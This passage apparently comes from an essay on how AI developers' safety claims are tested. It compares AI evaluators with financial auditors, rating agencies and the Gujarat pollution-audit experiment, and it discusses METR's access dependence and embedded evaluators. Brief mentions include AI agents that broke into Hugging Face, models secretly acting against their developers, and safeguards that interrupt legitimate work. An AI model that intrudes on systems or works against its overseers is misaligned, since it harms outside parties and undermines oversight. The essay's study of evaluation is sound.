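A developer can narrow the scope of its claim. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the safeguards on use are meant to stop the model from helping with extended, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to limit "universal jailbreaks", which get past the safeguards consistently, but not tricks that work only on particular requests. This claim is much easier to support than a claim that the model never helps with weapons. Anthropic stated the limits openly, and a narrow claim is more useful than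 a broad one if only the narrow one is true.

Readers may not notice that a claim about outside testing is narrow. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions that outside evaluators had access to the model, but what they had was an early snapshot, for testing the refusal policy. The results xAI reports are for the final version unless xAI states otherwise. Someone skimming the card could easily think that the outside evaluators had checked more than they did.

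The choice of test can matter just as much. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model that browses and acts online, gives results from two sets of requests for forbidden content. On the older set, the model responded safely at least 98.8% of the time in every category. On the newer set, which uses longer and more realistic conversations, it did so 80.3% of the time for threatening harassment. OpenAI published both results and planned to drop the older set, explaining that it had become too easy to be informative. A developer that wanted its model to look safer could have kept reporting only the older set.

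It is harder for outsiders to see how thoroughly a developer tested its model. OpenAI warned in the same card that its tests for dangerous capabilities give only a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more. If a team stops testing early, perhaps because a launch date is close, its model will look safer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers partly on how they tested, including what tools the model had and whether the testers used a version without the usual refusals.

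Developers can also change the tests after release. The change log in OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) records that on 22 September the company updated some of its alignment tests, added a note to the main text and put the new results in an appendix. Better tests are welcome, but anyone who accepted the original claim relied on the old ones.

A developer can also change the threshold, since it usually wrote the safety framework that sets it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of having changed an earlier commitment by the time it released Claude Opus 4. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept the original commitment, because it was only treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3. Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience, so some revisions must be improvements. Still, an auditor who checks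 a model only against the current version won't notice if last year's version required more.

A developer can report selectively without publishing anything false. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the product's launch, criticized OpenAI for saying nothing about the risk of the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, or about whether the company had put the required security controls in place.

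As a remedy, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a standard set of facts accompany every evaluation. An audit card covers who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

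The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information). The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25), poorly on their access and resources (0.35), and worst on how developers selected and paid them (0.15). Scores varied even within one company, with Google DeepMind's four documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

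A high score wouldn't mean an evaluation was good, since an evaluator who openly explained why nobody had reviewed her work would get full marks for that item. Audit cards would make it harder to hide a weak test, but the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example already knew everything about the investigation and still convicted 30 innocent people. A reviewer who learns from the card that a test is too easy also needs the power to demand another.

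Finally, a developer can use vaguer words. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and company leaders decide whether to approve them, with oversight from a board committee. "Sufficiently minimized" gives a reviewer much less to check than a five-point limit would.

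Vague wording in OpenAI's safety framework caused a public dispute in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI seemed to have left out safeguards that the framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify this in the system card, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it couldn't.

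OpenAI may well have meant this all along. But it published the clarification together with the model that needed it, and an outside reviewer had no earlier text to settle the question. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the same safeguards were in dispute again in July.

### Claims that err on the side of caution

Developers sometimes treat a model as more dangerous than they have shown it to be. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Its framework requires the stricter standard unless the company has shown that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. Anthropic had started preparing the protections before it had a model that needed them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

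Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5* system card gave the same reason for the same decision. In cybersecurity, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* called that model "very capable" but not High, and predicted that models would soon reach High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card later applied the High label because OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three new models as High in cybersecurity and biology but not in the ability to improve AI.

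A developer may pay for safeguards out of concern for society or only to protect itself, and the amount it pays can help show which. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would cost its developer 10 units and society 100. If safeguards would certainly prevent the disaster, a completely selfish developer would pay up to 2 units for them, while society would want it to pay up to 20. A developer that pays 1 unit could therefore have either motive, but self-interest is a much less convincing explanation if it pays 10.

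The 2025 decisions seem to have put a relatively small burden on the companies, although outsiders can't see all of it. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place, but expected its new filters to add only "moderate compute overhead". Neither company had to keep its model off the market. OpenAI also received some praise for its caution. NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the High classification without definitive evidence as good practice for the industry in *Risky Business*. The companies' concern could still be sincere. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that releasing ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

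A cautious label can also make the safety claim easier to accept. The developer no longer has to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which might take long and expensive trials. It claims instead that its safeguards work. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous might think there is only a 4% chance that the safeguards will fail, which is below society's threshold. She should then examine the safeguards much more closely than the capability tests.

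Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, is a better example of prudence. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Further tests confirmed the Critical level, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. These delays were presumably expensive, though caution about Astra's abilities doesn't explain all of them. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that didn't involve Astra.

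Caution also inconveniences users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Each such interruption is a small false rejection, and the people affected have little way of knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to justify it.

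Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. That follow-up costs money, and a developer that has already released its model has little reason to hurry. If companies put the strict label on each new model and never check whether it was needed, reviewers can no longer use the label to tell which models are dangerous.

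## Being chosen and paid by the party under review

A developer that expects a reviewer to refuse its claim can also keep the claim unchanged and find another reviewer. *Opinion shopping* means seeking out, or switching to, the reviewer expected to give the most favourable verdict. It is easiest under *client-pays*, where the party under review chooses and pays its reviewer, which is the normal way to buy a review. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

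### Paying, choosing and dismissing

A company that hires its own reviewer pays her, chooses her over her competitors, and can dismiss her if it dislikes how the work is going. Critics of this client-pays arrangement usually object to the payment, but a reform could remove one of the company's three powers over her and leave the other two.

The evaluator who loses 10 units from a false acceptance and 5 from a false rejection has an acceptance threshold of 33%. Suppose 3.5 of the 5 units for a false rejection are future work that the company would give to somebody else. Another 1 is the rest of her current fee, which she would lose if the company dismissed her halfway through. The last 0.5 is her regret at holding back a good model.

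| Arrangement | Her loss from a false rejection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays, chooses and can dismiss | 5 | 33% |
| Public fund pays, but company still chooses and can dismiss | 5 | 33% |
| Company pays and chooses, but can't dismiss her during the review | 4 | 29% |
| Company pays and can dismiss, but somebody else chooses | 1.5 | 13% |
| Company pays, but somebody else chooses and company can't dismiss | 0.5 | 4.8% |

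On these invented numbers, sending the fee through a public fund has no effect, because she still loses the same amount if she displeases the company, but taking away the company's choice of reviewer has a large effect. The last row matches society's threshold only because she loses so little from a false acceptance. If public blame for a disaster raised that loss to 100, her threshold would be 0.5%, the same as the overcautious official's.

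Money may also influence an evaluator in a way this arithmetic leaves out. Like the former Andersen auditors, she might lean towards whoever she thinks of as her client, even if that client can't punish her.

### How shopping inflates honest verdicts

Much of the theory of opinion shopping comes from bond ratings. A company or bank that sells a bond, called the issuer, asks a rating agency to judge how likely the bond is to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuer typically saw the rating first and paid only if it decided to publish. If it didn't like the rating, it could try another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". Moody's itself had lost business to it. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) cites a press report that the firm's share of ratings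 for commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

Shopping for evaluators can make verdicts too favorable even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that people who use a model beat the search-engine group by six points, so the company's claim that the gap is at most five is false. Evaluators measure the gap honestly, but with a typical error (standard deviation) of two points. A single evaluator will then report a gap of five or less 31% of the time. If the company quietly hires three evaluators and publishes only the lowest figure, that figure will be five or less 67% of the time and will average 4.3.

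Shopping for a favorable review works much less often when reviewers measure precisely. If the typical error were half a point, three evaluators would produce a passing figure only 7% of the time. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that, even if bond-rating agencies report truthfully, noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop at the expense of naive investors.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, found that adding a second agency can make things worse, even though two opinions contain more information than one. In their model, some investors are sophisticated and allow for the issuer's tricks, while others trust whatever rating they see. If an honest agency is right 80% of the time, for example, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from a single agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. The issuer can then publish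 the good rating and withhold the bad one, so the second agency's extra information is lost and trusting investors buy more bad investments.

This result depends on a fair number of investors trusting the ratings, because nobody can profit from shopping for ratings if every investor sees through it. It also depends on issuers being free to hide a rating. Two agencies would do better if issuers had to buy and publish both ratings.

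In the same model, the agencies may also be dishonest, inflating a rating when the fee is larger than the expected damage to their reputation. This is more likely when the client is large or comes back often. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which the three main agencies would charge for their initial work in advance, whatever they concluded. Bolton and colleagues calculated that the agreement would remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but leave issuers free to shop for the best one. The agreement could also make agencies careless, because they would already have been paid.

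Sophisticated readers don't fully solve the problem either. As with undisclosed tests, they can treat silence as bad news only if they know the company consulted other evaluators. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that when rational investors lack this information, they correct for shopping on average but still misjudge particular cases.

Using the numbers above, suppose that 30% of models have a true gap of six points and the rest have a gap of four. If the company hired one evaluator and she reported a gap of five points or less, there is a 16% chance that its claim is false. If it hired three and published only the lowest figure, and that figure was five or less, the chance is 23%. A reader who doesn't know how many evaluators were hired has to use an estimate between the two, which is unfair to a company that hired one and generous to a company that hired three.

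The companies can lose as well. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, they can't prove that they haven't shopped around for a good rating, so they buy more ratings than necessary. Requiring them to disclose which agencies they contacted would solve the problem in the model. American financial regulators proposed such a rule for ratings in 2009 but never adopted it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers are paid by the party they review comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the experiment hired a private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and wastewater pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict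 on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its right to audit.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of about 24,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors seem to have skipped some of the measurements.

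The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 plants, which they selected at random, during 2009 and 2010. At these plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. This is a *backcheck*, an independent repeat of part of a review, made to test the reviewer and not only the party under review.
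- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges backchecked a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors in advance.

Auditors hired and paid by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot, which is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the backchecks, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

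The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the backchecks' readings did not. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, both sets of readings would have bunched there. The auditors also reported fewer very clean readings than the backchecks found. An auditor helping a dirty client has no reason to make a clean plant look worse, but one who hasn't measured anything might write down a number just under the limit for both plants.

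Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But for dust and soot, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so the researchers could check whether the new system had simply attracted better auditors. They compared each firm's reports from plants that had hired it with its reports from plants that hadn't. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant hadn't hired it. Incompetence can't easily explain this gap, and extra income can't explain it, because the firm had the same skills and finances at both kinds of plant. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck reading at each plant, pointed in the same direction but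 was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Plants under the new system also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increased the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were real.

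The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants that narrowly failed. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Owners of very dirty plants therefore had much more to fear from an honest audit than owners of plants that narrowly failed.

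The Gujarat experiment can't show that reviewers should be paid from a neutral fund, because every plant under the new system got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the changes probably depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Even with random assignment, the old fee wouldn't have covered the cost of measuring anything.

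Some results hint at the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at plants that had hired them, perhaps because they realised that a backcheck could happen there too. However, the researchers didn't randomise either of these things. They also tested the system for no more than two years, and they warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

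Simply adding more checks seems to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to the experiment's funder, describes a second trial that roughly doubled government inspections from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, the plants received more citations for violations but didn't pollute significantly less.

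### Bond ratings and vehicle tests

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the opposite change in 1974, when it stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging bond issuers, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond's credit quality was low.

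This looks like good evidence that payment affects verdicts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts got worse. The benchmark was Moody's ratings, which weren't necessarily correct, and S&P might have been too harsh when investors were paying. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that charged investors. So the higher ratings may have corrected a bias towards false rejection.

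Rating agencies' conduct in the years before the financial crisis is harder to defend. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one agency that both assessed collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt that banks cut into slices, or tranches, of differing risk. The ratings department dealt with new business, while the surveillance department monitored deals the agency had already rated. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions about the same deals. Griffin and Tang ruled out several innocent explanations, including changes in the underlying debt, long gaps between the two departments' reports and the market's collapse in 2007. The agency was also more likely to downgrade the deals that had received the more favourable assumptions. Unlike in the S&P case, later events therefore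 suggest that one opinion was better, in this case the surveillance department's.

Researchers disagree about how much of the inflation came from shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for shopping. By contrast, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that top-rated (AAA) CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted *more* often than those with a single rating. Agencies also raised their ratings above what their own models implied when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that agencies were changing their ratings to keep business. If so, making issuers publish every rating wouldn't have helped much.

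Similar behaviour occurs in vehicle emissions testing, where each fee is tiny. In parts of the United States, private garages carry out the official tests and drivers choose which garage to visit. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and other facilities. Those with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Areas with many garages may differ in other ways, but the risk of losing customers is a plausible reason for the leniency. Prices were restricted, so garages that couldn't charge less could compete by making the test easier to pass.

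### Why accountants might behave better

Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit. Their defenders point out that most audits don't end in scandal, and argue that an auditor with many clients has too much to lose by protecting one of them. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each worth 5 units. If it refuses to sign one client's accounts, it may lose 5 units. If it signs false accounts and the resulting scandal drives away a fifth of its other clients, it loses 99. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 5%, and a lawsuit from investors would lower that threshold.

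Studies of audit fees give this argument some support. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between how often auditors warned that a struggling company might not survive and the fees they earned from it, either for the audit or for other services. Reynolds and Francis (2001) found that local offices of the largest accounting firms treated their bigger clients more strictly, if anything, perhaps because a failure there would do the most damage. But Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of managing their reported earnings, such as results that only just met analysts' forecasts.

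In all of these studies, the company hired the auditor. The studies compare auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less, so they can't show what would happen if somebody else did the hiring. A bias that affected all auditors equally wouldn't appear in the results. Companies that pay high fees may also differ from other companies in ways that affect their accounts.

The garages are a problem for the argument that reviewers with many clients can be stricter, because a garage has far more customers than an accounting firm and can easily do without any one of them. But nobody traces smog to a particular garage, so a garage risks little by being lenient.

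Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation probably works better in financial auditing, where a few large firms dominate, than it did in Gujarat. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices. But given the American accounting scandals, they doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator's oversight. After those scandals, Congress put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body in 2002. It let companies keep choosing their auditors and didn't require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended that requirement.

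### What carries over to AI

In the Gujarat study, the same audit firms gave different answers depending on who had hired them, and it is hard to see why AI evaluators would be immune. The study's reforms are less certain to work for AI, because the market for AI reviews is much smaller and safety is much harder to measure than soot.

An evaluator who specialises in the most capable models might have five possible clients. If each is worth 5 units and a scandal drives away a fifth of the other four clients' business, she loses 4 units, less than the 5 she would lose by offending her current client. She would then do better to sign even if she were certain of being found out. A worse scandal could drive away all four. Even in mortgage securities, business was concentrated enough to worry regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for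 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in one sample, according to Bolton and colleagues. Their model predicts that agencies inflate ratings more for important clients.

Developers can't easily shop for a favourable reviewer if only two organisations can run a particular test, and in theory one honest reviewer can be better than two. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, found in their model that rating agencies inflate ratings more under competition than under monopoly. So encouraging new firms to enter the market for AI audits could backfire if developers can still choose among them and hide the results. But having few reviewers also makes random assignment harder. The Gujarat scheme had 42 audit firms in its first year, all able to do much the same job, whereas an AI developer might reasonably object to being randomly assigned an evaluator with no knowledge of biological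 weapons. Reviewers also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

The biggest obstacle is probably the lack of an inexpensive way to check whether a model is actually safe. Backchecks in Gujarat measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, and the law limited that pollutant directly. In AI, a second evaluator could rerun a test on the same version of a model and catch someone who had invented results or scored them carelessly, but the rerun wouldn't show whether a model that passes is safe. If both evaluators used a test that was too easy, they would agree and both be wrong. An accuracy bonus based on such backchecks would reward evaluators for agreeing with one another.

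Investors can eventually check bond ratings against actual defaults, and can check them earlier, though only approximately, against market prices. In *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, Piccolo and Shapiro (2022) show in a model that informative prices for credit risk encourage accurate ratings by making errors easier to see. No comparable price exists for the risk that an AI model will help someone make a weapon.

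Imprecise measurement also gives developers more to gain from shopping for an evaluator, as the three honest evaluators showed. AI evaluators design their studies differently, so their results could easily differ by more than the margin that decides whether a model passes. Outsiders would find this shopping hard to notice, since evaluation reports rarely explain how the developer chose its evaluators. The pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors would also be hard to find. The researchers had more than 500 pairs of readings from plants that hired their own auditors, while a leading AI company releases only a handful of major models a year. If three models in a row came in just under the limit, it would be hard to tell whether that was luck.

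The dirtiest plants cleaned up because an honest report could get their electricity cut off. But an AI developer in the United States could still release its model after a damning report from a randomly assigned evaluator.

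## Outside AI evaluators and their dependence on developers

An evaluator who takes no money from AI companies may still be reluctant to upset them. Only the company that developed a model has a copy before release, so that company decides who may test it. If the company dislikes an evaluator's report, it can invite someone else next time without dismissing her, breaking a contract or giving a reason.

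*Access dependence* is a reviewer's reliance on the developer's continuing permission to see models, staff and documents. Reformers can replace a developer's fees with money from other sources, but only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* distinguishes between financial and access dependence in the case of METR, a prominent AI evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can test their unreleased models only as long as the companies allow it.

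Access dependence changes the reviewer's acceptance threshold in much the same way as a fee. As before, *p* is the probability that the claim is false, *L* is her loss from a false acceptance and *D* is her loss from a false rejection. Suppose she would also lose *A* if the company shut her out, and refusing the claim raises the chance of that by *c*, whether or not the refusal is correct. She then does better by accepting when

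*p* < (*D* + *cA*) / (*L* + *D*)

Suppose an evaluator whom the company doesn't pay would lose 20 from a false acceptance, because her donors support her to catch problems, and 0.5 from a false rejection, because she would regret holding back a good model. If her access were safe, her threshold would be 0.5/20.5, or 2.4%, which is stricter than society's 4.8%. But access might be worth 30 to her, since she couldn't do most of her work without it. If refusing adds a 10% chance of losing it, her threshold rises to 3.5/20.5, or 17%, which is much too lenient.

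### Money, free credits and permission to publish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from people who work at the leading AI companies. Earlier, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

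METR does accept "significant free tokens", which means free use of the companies' models, and the amounts can be large. Thieves who stole one of METR's access keys in March used up $600,000 of credits, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). METR wasn't paying for the credits, and nobody noticed for weeks. A company could therefore punish METR by withdrawing free access, which would make its work much more expensive, even if the company had never given it any money.

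METR also has to keep secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with AI companies and its access to their models. At the strictest level, METR restricts information even among its own staff. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without a policy like this, but the internal restrictions could keep evidence from a colleague who would have challenged a lenient verdict.

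Developers may also review what METR publishes. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to publish, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

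This sort of review needn't change an evaluator's conclusions. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, a staff member, Lucas Sato, listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review reasonable for a public document that METR didn't intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact". Similarly, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had earlier explained that METR hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. By late 2026, however, companies were presenting METR's work as roughly that kind of oversight.

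Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, permits more industry funding and publishes the amounts. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy lets Transluce charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but as of November 2026 it had never done so. The policy also bars funders from editorial control.

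Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is more concerned with what evaluators examine. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them, then report publicly. This would give evaluators something definite to test, but developers would decide much of the scope by writing the claims. Apollo also promotes its own product, Watcher. If developers became important customers for it, Apollo would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them.

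Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting company Accenture, a commercial evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. As a commercial firm, Accenture has a client to please and depends more on fees than a nonprofit like METR does, but it may depend less on access to unreleased models. Accenture would still have a large business if no AI company ever gave it that access again, whereas METR would lose much of its reason to exist.

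### Moving into the developer's offices

Evaluators have often had only a short time to test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on how well the company supervises its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a problem that arose long before there was a finished model to test.

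Apollo's solution is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it had begun the arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information.

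Krywko collected some objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, meeting the principal made too little difference to rule out chance, but that was a short chat between strangers, and months in the same office could plausibly do more. Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are no use without somebody to explain them. Keeping evaluators away from the staff to protect their impartiality would therefore make them worse at the job.

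Chiodo and Edwards also object to the redactions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Edwards replied that redaction would be a political and commercial question. The proprietary category seems wide enough to cause trouble, because an unfavourable finding about how a company trains its models will usually include proprietary details of that training.

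Developers can also easily withdraw evaluators' access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. In reply to Amodei, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

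OpenAI's version shows how much discretion the developer keeps, since no outsider could make the company offer more than it did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise.

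By Anthropic's own definition, independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition. But an organisation that needs the company's laptops, offices and permission to do its work is operationally dependent on it in the ordinary sense, so the embedded arrangement creates some of the dependence that the definition rules out.

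### Who counts as independent?

Signatories to the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complained in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore keep this promise with reviews of very different quality, and one could even hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work.

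Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance she discusses, so the minimum qualifications she wants would probably be good for its business. Her description of the accord is still correct, as anyone can check against its short text. Her remedy deserves more suspicion, because accreditation can show that a firm follows a proper procedure but doesn't stop the client from hiring a different accredited firm the next year.

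Evaluators had already written their own definition in AEF-1, a standard published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's *Governance* explains that Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, so the people who wrote the rules are among those who have to follow them. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Under the standard, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts that bear on the evaluation.

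The forum then turned to the developers' side of the arrangement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people who work for evaluators. It sets five conditions:

- AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
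- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
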